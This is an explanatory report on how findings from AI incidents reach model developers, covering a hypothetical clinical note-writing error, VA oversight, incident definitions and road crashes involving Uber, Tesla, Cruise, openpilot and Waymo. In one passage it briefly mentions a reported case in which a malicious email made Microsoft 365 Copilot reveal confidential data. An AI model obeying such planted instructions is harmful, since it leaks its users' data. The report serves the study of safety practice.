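# How findings from AI incidents reach the developers of the models involved

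## The parties, the terms and the path of a finding

AI incident investigation establishes how an AI system caused harm, or nearly did. Its methods come largely from aviation, medicine and industrial safety, which study accidents mainly to prevent them. An added difficulty with AI is that the organisation where the harm happens often did not build the model and may never have spoken to the company that did. A hospital, for example, can have a correct explanation of what went wrong that never reaches the developer, and the model can go on making the same mistake elsewhere.

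In an invented case, a hospital buys a product that listens to appointments and drafts the medical note. The seller built the app, the templates and the link to the patient record, but pays another company per use for the underlying AI model. A surgeon tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner five days before an operation, but the instruction in the draft note is to continue it. The surgeon signs the note between appointments. A week later, a nurse reads the instruction to the patient over the phone, and the patient bleeds badly in surgery.

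The model developer is the company that trained the model, the product maker is the company that sells the note-writing product, and the deployer is the hospital that uses it. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a policy statement from a US government agency, points out that a deployer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) is also acting as a developer. NTIA also wanted deployers to tell developers about "actual impacts" so that developers could adjust their systems.

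Hospitals already use AI in roughly this way. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national hospital network. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found 79 clinical prompts in a collection that staff had shared, 56 of them for writing notes. The review cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5 per cent and an omission rate of 3.5 per cent. The study rated 44 per cent of the hallucinations and 17 per cent of the omissions as major. It classed a hallucination as major if it might affect diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

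### Incident, near miss and finding

An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, as in the case of the bleeding patient. If the nurse had thought the instruction odd and called the surgeon, the same faulty note would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, adds that the event could have caused a loss "under different conditions or in a different environment". Here, the different condition could be a less experienced nurse.

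A finding is what an investigation concludes about how and why the event happened. A developer could work on a finding such as "The model drops words when two people speak at once", but has no use for "The patient kept taking the drug", even though it is true.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares this with the stricter definition from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which requires an incident to lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls anything that "could plausibly lead" to such harm a hazard. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda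 (2024) classify near misses as hazards. Hazards also include conditions without an event, such as a gap in the training data that has not yet hurt anybody. Legal definitions differ too. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions and found that the EU's reporting duty depends on harm, while California's and New York's duties cover some events before any harm occurs.

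How a collection defines an incident determines what people can later learn from its records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools three incident collections and keeps only records of harm that occurred. This rule is sensible for a study of harm, but it excludes the near misses that the AI Incident Database accepted. Someone searching such a dataset for faults in note-writing software would find cases where patients bled but not cases where a nurse prevented the harm, even though the fault was the same. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls near misses a valuable source of learning for this reason. According to Sidhu and colleagues, however, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. They also give an argument against wider reporting, which is that people would have to write and read all the additional reports.

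If the same model drops the same word in forty hospitals, it is not settled whether that counts as one incident or forty. If it is recorded as forty, each under a different hospital's name, readers could easily miss that the same model was involved every time.

### Six steps from harm to a better model

Before the model handles the next patient's instructions correctly, someone has to detect the event, gather evidence, settle on a cause, deliver the finding to the developer, change the model or its tests, and check that the change worked. A finding can be lost at any of these six steps.

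*Detection* can fail without anyone noticing. The surgical team sees a bleed and somebody reports it as a medication error, with no reason yet to ask what wrote the note. This seems to happen at VA, whose safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. One of VA's discussion sites for its chat tools had 10,997 active users over 90 days, so it seems unlikely that AI played no part in any error. The AI lead at VA's patient safety centre gave the inspectors a likelier explanation, which is that a safety manager may file the report under the patient's outcome and not mention the tool. VA also cannot tell afterwards which records AI helped to write. It has since agreed to add an AI category to the reporting system.

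If the hospital does suspect the tool, the *evidence* it needs includes the recording, the draft as it stood before the surgeon signed, the instructions that the product maker's software sent to the model, and the exact model version. It probably has the signed note. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) causes harm, and most of the list applies to a note-writing product. Developers and deployers hold much of this material, but they may not keep it for long. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they ordinarily stored nothing. A hospital worried about confidentiality has good reason to sign such an agreement, but it then has no transcript to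 request if a patient complains six weeks after the recording.

Thin evidence also distorts what investigators identify as the cause. They can only blame what they can see, which here is a surgeon's signature under a wrong instruction.

Suppose they still get it right and trace the error to overlapping speech. *Delivery* now depends on the product maker, because the hospital's contract is with that company, and the hospital may not know whose model the product uses. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case like this. A company updates its speech-to-text model, which improves overall but gets worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The faulty notes feed a second company's model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions become less accurate, and several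 hospitals stop using it. The speech company may not know that its update had this effect, and the sepsis company may not know that the speech model exists.

Standard forms do not necessarily show who should receive a finding. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose 29 fields for the OECD, of which seven are compulsory. The names of the AI system and of the organisation that developed or deployed it are optional. A reporter could therefore complete every compulsory field without naming an organisation to which the finding could be sent.

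A developer that receives a finding weighs it against the other work it could do. Overlapping speech in a surgical clinic may be a tiny share of the developer's traffic. Meanwhile, the product maker might add a line telling the model to take care with drug names and then regard the matter as closed, even though the developer has changed nothing.

The *check* is the hardest step for outsiders to see. In the example, it would mean running the surgeon's recording, and a few hundred like it, through the corrected model and every later version. Engineers call this a regression test, which is a test built from a past failure to detect its return. A test of average accuracy would miss this failure, since the speech model that Hopkins and colleagues imagine got better on average. In a real case from 2025, researchers reported that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant,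 reveal confidential data. Microsoft received the report and fixed the flaw, so delivery and change both worked. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outside investigators would need activity logs and a record of the changes to judge whether the fix was adequate, and the public notices left out such details.

### Where the cause can lie

The wrong note has several candidate explanations, and more than one may be true.

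- The training data held too few recordings of people talking over each other.
- The training method rewarded notes that read smoothly, so the model learned to fill a gap when it should have left one.
- The product maker's software cut the audio into pieces, and the word "stop" fell on a cut.
- The surgeon did not read the note.
- The hospital booked appointments so tightly that no surgeon could have, and had never tested the product on its own clinics.

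Ezell and colleagues place the first two of these among the "system factors", along with the system prompt and scaffolding, which belong to the software around the model. The system prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies every use of a product. Scaffolding is the code that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs. The distinction affects how a fault can be corrected. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a modification of the system prompt, which could be corrected without retraining the model.

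Their scheme also covers the circumstances of use, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hidden instructions, and has a category for "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an input or misjudging its significance. The dropped word fits that category well enough, but the category does not show what needs to be fixed, because something in the system or its circumstances caused the error.

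Aviation has older schemes for classifying the failures of people and organisations. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite, starts from the unsafe act and works up through preconditions and supervision to the organisation. If a surgeon makes an error, for example, an investigator who looks beyond the act itself may find that the appointment schedule contributed to it.

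Who has to act depends on which cause the investigator stops at. If it is the surgeon, the hospital reminds staff to proofread. If it is the cut in the audio, the product maker rewrites some code. There is reason to ask the model developer for a different model only if the investigator traces the cause to the training data or method. Each company in the chain can see this too. Hopkins and colleagues describe how the downstream firm blames a change in the model, while the upstream firm blames how its customer integrated the model, and neither can prove the other wrong when records are poor.

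Reporting forms can also influence the answer. The OECD framework requires a reporter to say how the AI system relates to the incident. One option is "direct cause", illustrated by a self-driving car that misreads road signals. Perset and colleagues' example of overreliance, an indirect link, is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. Even a model trained on flawed data appears under "human error". Reporters may tick several boxes, so the hospital could also record the model's part. Still, someone who follows the examples closely would attribute the blood-thinner case to the doctor.

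VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of the individual user. VA's inspectors rejected the comparison and faulted VA itself for not applying to these tools the testing and monitoring it required for Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated note-writing product with a similar function. They addressed all three of their recommendations to VA's Under Secretary for Health. Microsoft makes one of the two tools, but the inspectors' authority covers VA's own programmes, so they were never likely to address a recommendation to a model developer.

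### What a developer can change

A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Some remedies change those numbers, while others change only what surrounds the model.

| Change | In the hospital example | Alters the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add recordings of overlapping speech with correct transcripts, then train again | Yes |
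| Reward, the score that training pushes the model's outputs to raise | Mark a note down heavily when it misstates a drug instruction | Yes |
| Rules around the model | Rewrite the system prompt, or add a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to hold back doubtful notes | No |
| Evaluations, repeatable tests of behaviour | Run every new version on recordings like the surgeon's | No |
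| Where customers may use it | Forbid its use for medication instructions | No |

Product makers and deployers can do several of these things themselves. The model developer usually has to do any retraining, unless a product maker can fine-tune the model.

Developers have fair reasons to try an outer rule first. It is quick, they can withdraw it, and retraining can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which edits to a model lowered its scores on several benchmarks, and note that rewarding models for turning down malicious requests can make them refuse too much. But a system prompt in the developer's own chatbot may be absent when another company's software calls the model directly, as the hospital's product does, so the developer could fix its chatbot completely without helping the hospital. New training reaches every product that moves to the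 new version. An evaluation does not protect patients by itself, but the developer needs one to tell whether the other changes worked.

### Preventing a recurrence and settling liability

The purpose of an investigation partly determines which of these changes anyone requests. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the policy goal first among seven features that distinguish reporting systems. In aviation, the goal is prevention. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that Annex 13, the international standard on investigating aircraft accidents, requires investigation of near misses under a no-blame principle. Such an investigation can list every contributing factor, including those for which nobody was at fault, and a near miss is as suitable a subject as a crash.

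A court, by contrast, has to decide who owes what to the injured patient, and the surgeon's signature may be enough for that. The hospital's insurer pays and the case closes, but the model still drops the word. Hopkins and colleagues therefore distinguish compensation, which they call "reparation", from correcting the harm ("repair") and stopping the next one ("prevention"). The prospect of a lawsuit also discourages candour, because an engineer's memo admitting that the model loses words in overlapping speech would help the patient's lawyer as much as it would help every other hospital.

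A company that expects to be liable for the next injury has a financial reason to fund the repair, whereas one that receives only advice from a no-blame inquiry may delay it. The VA Office of Inspector General, for example, can recommend changes but not compel them, and it states that its findings do not establish legal liability. It warned of the risk to patients in January 2026. VA accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the third in principle, and set a target date of April 2027 for all of them.

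## Uber, Tesla, Cruise and openpilot: dividing cause between people and software

Two federal bodies investigate crashes on American roads, and only one of them can force a company to act. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which lacks that power, is an independent agency that investigates accidents in every mode of transport. It selects a small number of road crashes, reconstructs them in detail and issues a probable cause for each. This is its formal conclusion about why the crash happened, and it may name people, software and organisations together. The board then sends recommendations to those who could prevent similar crashes. Carmakers are free to ignore these recommendations, and federal law keeps the board's reports out of evidence in suits for damages.

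The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicles and their equipment. Its Office of Defects Investigation decides whether a product has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. An inquiry usually starts as a preliminary evaluation and becomes an engineering analysis if the evidence supports going further. NHTSA can then order a recall, a formal remedy for a safety defect, which for software is usually an update. Manufacturers usually file the recall themselves once the agency presses them. NHTSA can also open a recall query afterwards to find out whether the remedy worked, as it has with Tesla and Waymo. It is therefore one of the few bodies with legal power over the last of the six steps, the check.

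Neither body approves a driving system before it goes on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. Members of Congress have introduced bills to adapt those standards to automated vehicles since the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017), according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In 2026 the Department's work on automated driving included removing old requirements. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. New rules on how a car should behave are harder to issue because an executive order of January 2025 requires ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

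When the problem was driving behaviour itself, the Department relied on persuasion. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* describes how it urged developers to find fixes for driverless cars that obstruct police, fire engines and ambulances. So a bad driving decision still tends to reach the regulator as a possible defect, after crashes have happened, and a lot depends on how the regulator hears of those crashes.

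### The Standing General Order on crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency identifies, and it covers two kinds of system (Wiacek, 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*). Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) monitors the road itself, at least in some conditions. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

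NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. Since June 2025, they have had five days after receiving notice of a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. They report minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only consequence was that a vehicle was towed.

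In 2026 NHTSA took comments on extending the order. It expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year for the next three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, thinks this estimate is too low and complained that the cost of finding, investigating and reporting crashes will grow as more cars include the technology.

A larger weakness lies in the word "notice", because a company that never hears of a crash has nothing to report. No federal rule requires a car to record what its driving system was doing. The NTSB met this problem when it investigated two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in 2024. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, when they hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night. The car in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph. According to the NTSB's announcement of its findings, neither the driver nor the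 system braked or steered just before either impact. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, citing the board's report, says that Ford learned of the San Antonio death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia deaths a month later, when the board's investigators called. Ford's cars did send data to the company for engineers to study, but Ford had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

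Tesla collects far more data from its cars, but in August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection and told the agency it had fixed the fault. Both cases show why ranking carmakers by number of reported crashes is close to worthless, since a company with poor data looks safer than one with good data.

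The reports show patterns better than causes. Wiacek's team at NHTSA sorted 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems by the type of collision and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as turning or slowing. An engineer can use this to decide where to look, but not to identify the line of code or gap in the training data at fault. Occasionally a company volunteers more detail. One report from January 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, is apparently about a May Mobility minivan in a minor collision at an intersection. In it, the company explained that it had received a "solution" that lowered a braking parameter to stop the vehicle from braking for pedestrians who were on a crosswalk but still far from its lane. This one-paragraph account includes both a finding and a change, which altered a setting without any retraining.

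### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had written the software, fitted it to the car and run the tests, so it was the model developer, product maker and deployer. The finding easily reached the people who needed it because they were helping the NTSB read the logs.

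The board's report, adopted in November 2019, reconstructs how the software detected and classified Herzberg. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. An alert driver could have stopped in that time.

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
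| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Along the lane to the left, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its recent positions with a goal based on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they were stationary. The crucial flaw was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. A person crossing a road at a steady walk is easy to predict, but detecting her movement requires at least two positions, and each change of class left the software with only one.

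Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have saved her, because the software was designed to assign the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians at a crosswalk, and she was not at one.

When the software did place her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, a second design choice delayed its reaction. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because false alarms had made the car brake violently for nothing. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the car would not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the car was to sound a warning and slow down gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from conflicting.

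All this left the operator to handle the emergency, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It then listed two further factors, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

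The board's statement of probable cause omits the discarded positions, the crosswalk rule and the one-second pause, although the board analysed them at length. The omission is arguably reasonable, because the software was a prototype that everyone expected to fail sometimes, and Uber paid the operator to catch the failures. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But researchers knew long before 2018 that people tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that rarely errs, and Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash. The board accepted much of this when it named the company's oversight as a contributing factor, but someone who read only the first sentence of the probable cause would conclude that the remedy was a better operator.

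Uber changed both the software and the supervision before the report was finished. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then resumed with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer paused before an emergency response. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. By Uber's account, the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

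That replay is the clearest example of a check in any of these driving cases, but it was Uber's own simulation of a single event, and the engineers knew the right answer when they ran it. The board's one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a safety management system, a formal way to identify and control risks across an organisation. It did not address the classifier or the path prediction. Prosecutors took a narrower view of cause. They found no basis for charging Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

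### Tesla Autopilot and the attention of its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance, so the person at the wheel is a customer with no training and no employer to check on them. The NTSB first investigated a death under Autopilot after a Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. In 2017 the board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on automation. It added that Tesla's design had let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system on a road Tesla had not intended it for.

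The board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla at that time relied on detecting small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is there but little about where the driver is looking. Tesla was the only one of the six companies that did not reply.

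In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a concrete-backed barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. This time the board listed the software first in its probable cause. Autopilot's limitations had led it to steer the car into the area between two diverging lanes. The driver had not responded, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. At its February 2020 meeting on the case, the board's chairman complained that Tesla had still not answered the 2017 recommendations. His successor wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in October 2021 to ask again.

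Tesla has said publicly that drivers must stay attentive with their hands on the wheel, that it tells them so in its manuals and warnings, and that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on than off. The last claim is hard to interpret because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where all cars crash less often per mile. Tesla started using its cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021, perhaps partly because of the National Transportation Safety Board, but without a formal reply from Tesla to the board, nobody outside the company can tell.

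NHTSA closed an early Autopilot inquiry in 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents, where police cars or fire engines had their lights flashing. According to figures reproduced in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla autopilot fsd nhtsa investigation report crash death*, the agency examined 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023, in which 29 people died. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, resulting in 14 deaths and 49 injuries. The larger total includes crashes in which another vehicle hit the Tesla, so not all 956 can be counted as failures of Autopilot.

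NHTSA concluded that drivers "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task". In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, longer than an attentive driver needs to react. The agency judged the defect to be Tesla's controls for keeping drivers attentive, which it found too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It therefore faulted the company, but took for granted that Autopilot will sometimes fail to stop for a fire engine.

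The December 2023 recall followed the same reasoning. It covered about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

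NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and its own tests had raised doubts. Some of the new measures required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse them. Within months, NHTSA had evidence that the update might be too weak. This was faster than in almost any other case in this field, and it depended on crash reports that kept coming in after the recall.

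The recall changed how Autopilot supervised the driver but not the driving model. In September 2021, a few weeks after the inquiry opened, Tesla changed the model with a separate update that let Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark and slow down. The following month, NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter why it had not filed a recall for the update. A recall creates a public record of the defect and the remedy, whereas a routine update may leave outsiders with nothing to check.

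More recent investigations examine the software more closely. They concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still needs a supervising driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how the system copes with poor visibility, such as glare or fog, and counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. When it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, NHTSA (2026) listed six further incidents that might be related. Tesla had updated the part of the system that detects when the cameras' view is impaired, and NHTSA wanted to know which cars could take the update, how much loss of visibility it could detect, and what alerts it gave the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, describes the possible defect as a failure to detect the loss of visibility and alert the driver in time to respond, which would involve both the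 model and the supervision of the driver.

Another inquiry, from October 2025, concerns the software's driving decisions. NHTSA had gathered 58 incidents in which Full Self-Driving broke traffic laws, for instance by going through red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Fourteen led to crashes, and 23 people were hurt. It is hard to blame only the driver's lack of engagement when the software drives through a red light, even if a quick driver might have braked.

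### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis, so it could not attribute any part of a crash to an inattentive driver in its own car. On 2 October 2023, however, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

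Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, explained why the taxi moved a second time. At impact, the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position was inaccurate, and it registered the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to move out of the road after a side impact, but to stay where it was after a frontal impact with a person. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs while the taxi dragged her, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

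The case is easier to understand as two events with two causes. The Nissan driver set off the first, and a human driving the taxi might well have hit the pedestrian too. Software was almost entirely responsible for the second, since a human driver who felt such an impact would have had reason to get out and look.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles in November 2023 to update their collision-detection software so that a taxi would stay put after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The finding led to this change within five weeks, but the remedy Cruise described addressed only the car's response to an impact, not its ability to recognise a person underneath it.

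Cruise could move quickly because, unlike the regulators, it held all the evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, stated that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported that Cruise employees had meant to play the whole video at their meetings with officials and rely on it to show the dragging. A bad internet connection interfered, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than a hundred people at Cruise already knew of it.

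Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse than whatever happened in those meetings. Its first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order described the collision but omitted that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in 2024, and later that year accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. If the omission had gone uncorrected, the federal record would have shown a taxi braking for a pedestrian whom someone else had thrown into its path, with no apparent fault to fix. Under a reporting requirement, regulators depend on what the company chooses to write, at least until someone compares it with the video.

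General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, so there was little chance to see how the repaired software would perform over tens of millions of miles.

### openpilot, a driving system without its own car

Uber, Tesla and Cruise each controlled the software in the cars that crashed. comma.ai sells a $999 device that owners attach to the windscreen of a car they already have. It plugs into the car's electronics and runs openpilot, a driver-assistance program that comma publishes as open source, so anyone may read and alter the code. openpilot interprets the road using a neural network (a model that learns from examples), which comma trains on driving data from its users.

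On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of openpilot and about 30,000 comma devices from three generations. In all five crashes under investigation, a car with a comma device ran into a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA wrote in its opening document that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The agency confirmed that the device was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but a device can be on without steering the car, so this does not yet prove that openpilot was driving in all of them.

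The agency pieced the cases together from Standing General Order reports, a consumer complaint and inquiries to police. In the Missouri case, Honda supplied evidence about another company's product, a comma device. A 2020 Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph in September 2025, and Honda's report drew on police and court papers, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from the Chinese motor-industry outlet 汽车商业评论. The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. A comma device has a camera that is supposed to detect a sleeping driver. Investigators will need to find out whether the camera was working, what warnings the device gave, and what the system did when the driver didn't respond.

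A fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whose software was running. A Toyota RAV4 hit a police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident. The police car was empty, but two passengers in the back of the Toyota died, according to *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Toyota's device had FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. comma also reported to NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software.

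comma sets rules for such versions. Their developers may not weaken the driver monitoring or remove the limits on abnormal steering and braking commands, and anyone who changes certain safety code has to keep the tests for it. But comma does not control what an owner installs. If FrogPilot's developers added the fault, the finding belongs with them. If FrogPilot inherited it from openpilot's perception model, it belongs with comma, and official users are at risk as well.

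The carmaker is a third candidate, because openpilot controls both steering and speed in some cars but only steers in others, leaving the braking to the car's original cruise control. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, relays reports from Rivian owners that early versions for their cars relied on Rivian's own radar to keep a distance, though he had not confirmed that this was still the case. In such a car, a failure to brake for a stationary vehicle might have little to do with comma's model. Comma could also do less about a sleeping driver, since its device could not slow the car down.

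comma knew about the general weakness. Its website warns that a stationary vehicle in the same lane can affect openpilot's performance, and that the software limits how hard it will brake. It had also worked on the problem before NHTSA stepped in. The release notes for *openpilot 0.10* report much better detection of stopped cars ahead, especially on approach at low speed. The engineers got this by adjusting how the software filtered its data about the car in front, in a driving mode that still used a conventional rule for following other cars. The known crashes happened a good deal faster. Besides the Accord at 82 mph, a Toyota Corolla hit a stationary car in Utah in July 2026 at about 56 mph, so an improvement at low speed may not have helped either of them.

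NHTSA has not reached a finding or taken a position on how to divide the blame, and its investigation has so far changed neither the model nor the way drivers are supervised. In its opening document, NHTSA sets comma's advertising, which promises hours of driving without intervention, beside the small print that tells drivers to stay alert. This is the same argument about overreliance as in the Tesla cases, but comma, which invited the reliance, did not build the car.

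Although comma does not make cars, NHTSA has authority over it because the agency regulates equipment as well as vehicles. In 2016 NHTSA demanded safety information about comma's first product, and the company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product and published the software about a month later. The agency has also pursued other developers of driving software directly. In May 2026 it opened an inquiry into 16 crashes in Texas and named Avride, which develops the driving system, as the manufacturer. The crashes involved, among other things, how the system changed lanes and responded to other vehicles. When NHTSA treats the developer as the manufacturer, its findings take a much shorter path to the people who can retrain the model, because the agency writes to them directly.

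With openpilot, the letter may not be enough. comma can send an update to owners who run its official software, but an owner who runs FrogPilot would get the repair only after FrogPilot's developers had copied it into their own version. A recall of comma's product would not require those developers to copy it.

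## Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, develops the driving software, runs the taxi service and owns the cars, so it is model developer, product maker and deployer at once. It can update its whole fleet in under two weeks and does not share comma's difficulty in getting a repair to its users. In autumn 2025, its driverless taxis began driving past stopped school buses. Documents about this from Waymo, a Texas school district and two federal agencies form the most complete public record of a finding passing through all six steps.

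When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers have to stop and stay stopped, because a child may cross in front of them. Nobody has reported an injury in any of the Waymo bus cases, which makes them near misses.

### How the August release made cars drive on

Waymo explained the cause in a recall report filed on 10 December 2025, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars with the affected software would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

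Two parts of the software together caused this. The older part keeps Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is usually sensible, since a taxi blocking a bus that is trying to pull out should move. The other part predicts what nearby road users intend to do. Waymo changed its prediction method in the release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

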